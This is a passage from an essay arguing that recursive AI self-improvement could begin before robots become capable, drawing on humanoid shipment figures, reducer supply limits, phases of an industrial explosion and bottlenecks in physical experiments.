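The calculation assumes that AI can do all the necessary work. Binder argues that a system able to do every remote job could also operate a robot, because some remote jobs require real-time control and spatial reasoning. That may be true, but Moravec's paradox suggests that AI could become excellent at research well before it can do every remote job, so a software explosion could begin while robots are still clumsy.

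The physical route does depend on robots, but their success in strangers' homes is an imperfect measure of how close it is. Most production takes place in factories, where engineers can arrange the work to suit the machine. Binder notes that a robot doesn't need fingers to hold a drill if the drill is attached to its arm. The ability to work in open environments matters more for construction and repairs, which are less predictable.

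Growth can begin before every task is automated. Binder calculates that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow up to 20-fold without more workers, because everyone else could move to the remaining tasks. This assumes that those workers could learn the tasks and get to where the work is.

### How many humanoids there are

Current production is tiny by comparison. Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) reports that more than 22,000 humanoid robots were shipped in the first half of the year. The firm counted over 16,000 more in the third quarter, bringing the nine-month total above 38,000, according to Ведомости's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026).

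Other counts differ. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) reports that Smart Analytics Global counted 19,100 humanoids in the first half of the year, while a Chinese industry alliance claimed more than 30,000 from Chinese companies alone. All three figures are small for an industry whose robots might one day replace much of the world's manual labour.

According to Counterpoint, more than 60% of the humanoids shipped in the first half of the year went to entertainment, performance, data production and research. Manufacturing received 13% and warehousing and logistics 5%, together about 4,000 robots. The shipments show that companies can build humanoids, but they are weak evidence that humanoids can do useful work.

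At the third-quarter rate, manufacturers would ship about 64,000 humanoids a year. Reaching 10 million a year would take a little over seven doublings, or less than four years if production doubled every six months, as it has recently, and more than seven years if it doubled once a year. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) warns against extrapolating from the recent growth because it began from such a small base.

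Denain and Rivière also identify a part that could limit production: the reducer, a gearbox that lets a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers a year, and a typical humanoid needs six, so the existing supply could support at most 500,000 humanoids a year. Suppliers can expand, but that takes time, as does building new factories. They think that if demand soared at the end of 2027, production of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 would be clearly achievable, and 5 to 10 million plausible.

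### People working under AI direction

Davidson and MacAskill describe three phases of an industrial explosion. In the first, AI directs human workers, who can build the first robots. In the second, machines can reproduce without human labour. The third is atomically precise manufacturing, or building things atom by atom.

An AI system could plan a factory, order the parts and guide human workers through each stage of assembly, without needing robots that can do the manual work. Denain and Rivière estimate that producing 10 million humanoids a year would take roughly 40,000 construction workers to build the factories, then 40,000 to 120,000 people to run them. That is a small workforce for such a large industry, so a shortage of robot labour need not prevent the first big expansion. Binder expects that more people might work in factories during the early boom.

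People can start the physical expansion, but for it to sustain itself, machines must eventually do most of the work. The reason robots can't learn to scrub pans from written instructions also applies to some extent to people. Physical Intelligence points out that even expert instructions are only a starting point for someone learning the violin. A new factory worker already knows how to hold tools, but skilled trades take practice. More importantly, the number of workers can't double every year.

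### Where robot limits do matter

Robots' limits matter most if r is too low for software to keep accelerating on existing chips. Further progress will then depend on new chip factories, data centres and power plants. People can build these, but much more slowly than a computer can copy a program. Robots' abilities would therefore affect how far and how fast recursive self-improvement goes, even though it could begin without them.

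Physical experiments also take time that better software can't always eliminate. A company can run thousands of copies of a program at once, but a robot has to practise in real time. More robots can practise in parallel, although ENPIRE's eight robots were only about 2.5 times as fast as one. Research on chips and materials also takes time because scientists have to make a sample before they can test it. Simulation can replace some of these tests but not all of them, as shown by the robots that worked in simulation and failed on real doors.

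Feedback is another bottleneck. Computers can check many software experiments automatically, while robot practice still often depends on people to judge attempts and reset scenes. Han and colleagues note that recursion can appear in digital systems before there is convincing evidence of it in physical ones. The software evidence is limited too, because much of METR's evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. The acceleration could be smaller for research whose value is harder to measure.

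AI also depends on people to repair data centres, keep power plants running and make replacement chips. A system could improve its own algorithms quickly and still stop working if people withdrew their labour. This limits its independence, but the definition of RSI doesn't require independence. People could keep the hardware running throughout a software explosion, as they do now.

### From software to robots

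Progress in robotics also depends partly on progress in software, which the argument from clumsy robots leaves out. General coding agents already help with robot research. They wrote training code for ENPIRE and repaired failed movements for RoboEvo². A better coding agent can speed up this work even if it has never controlled an arm. For example, RoboEvo² trained a better policy with GPT-6 Astra as its agent than with a smaller model.

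Better software can also make existing hardware more useful. Denain and Rivière cite Physical Intelligence, whose robots do precise work with simple grippers. Developers can copy a better policy to every compatible robot almost immediately, whereas replacing the robots would take years.

Rapid progress in AI research could therefore come first and improve robots later, because robots need physical tests and manufacturing. In that case, anyone who waited for robots to become good at housework before taking RSI seriously would take it seriously too late.
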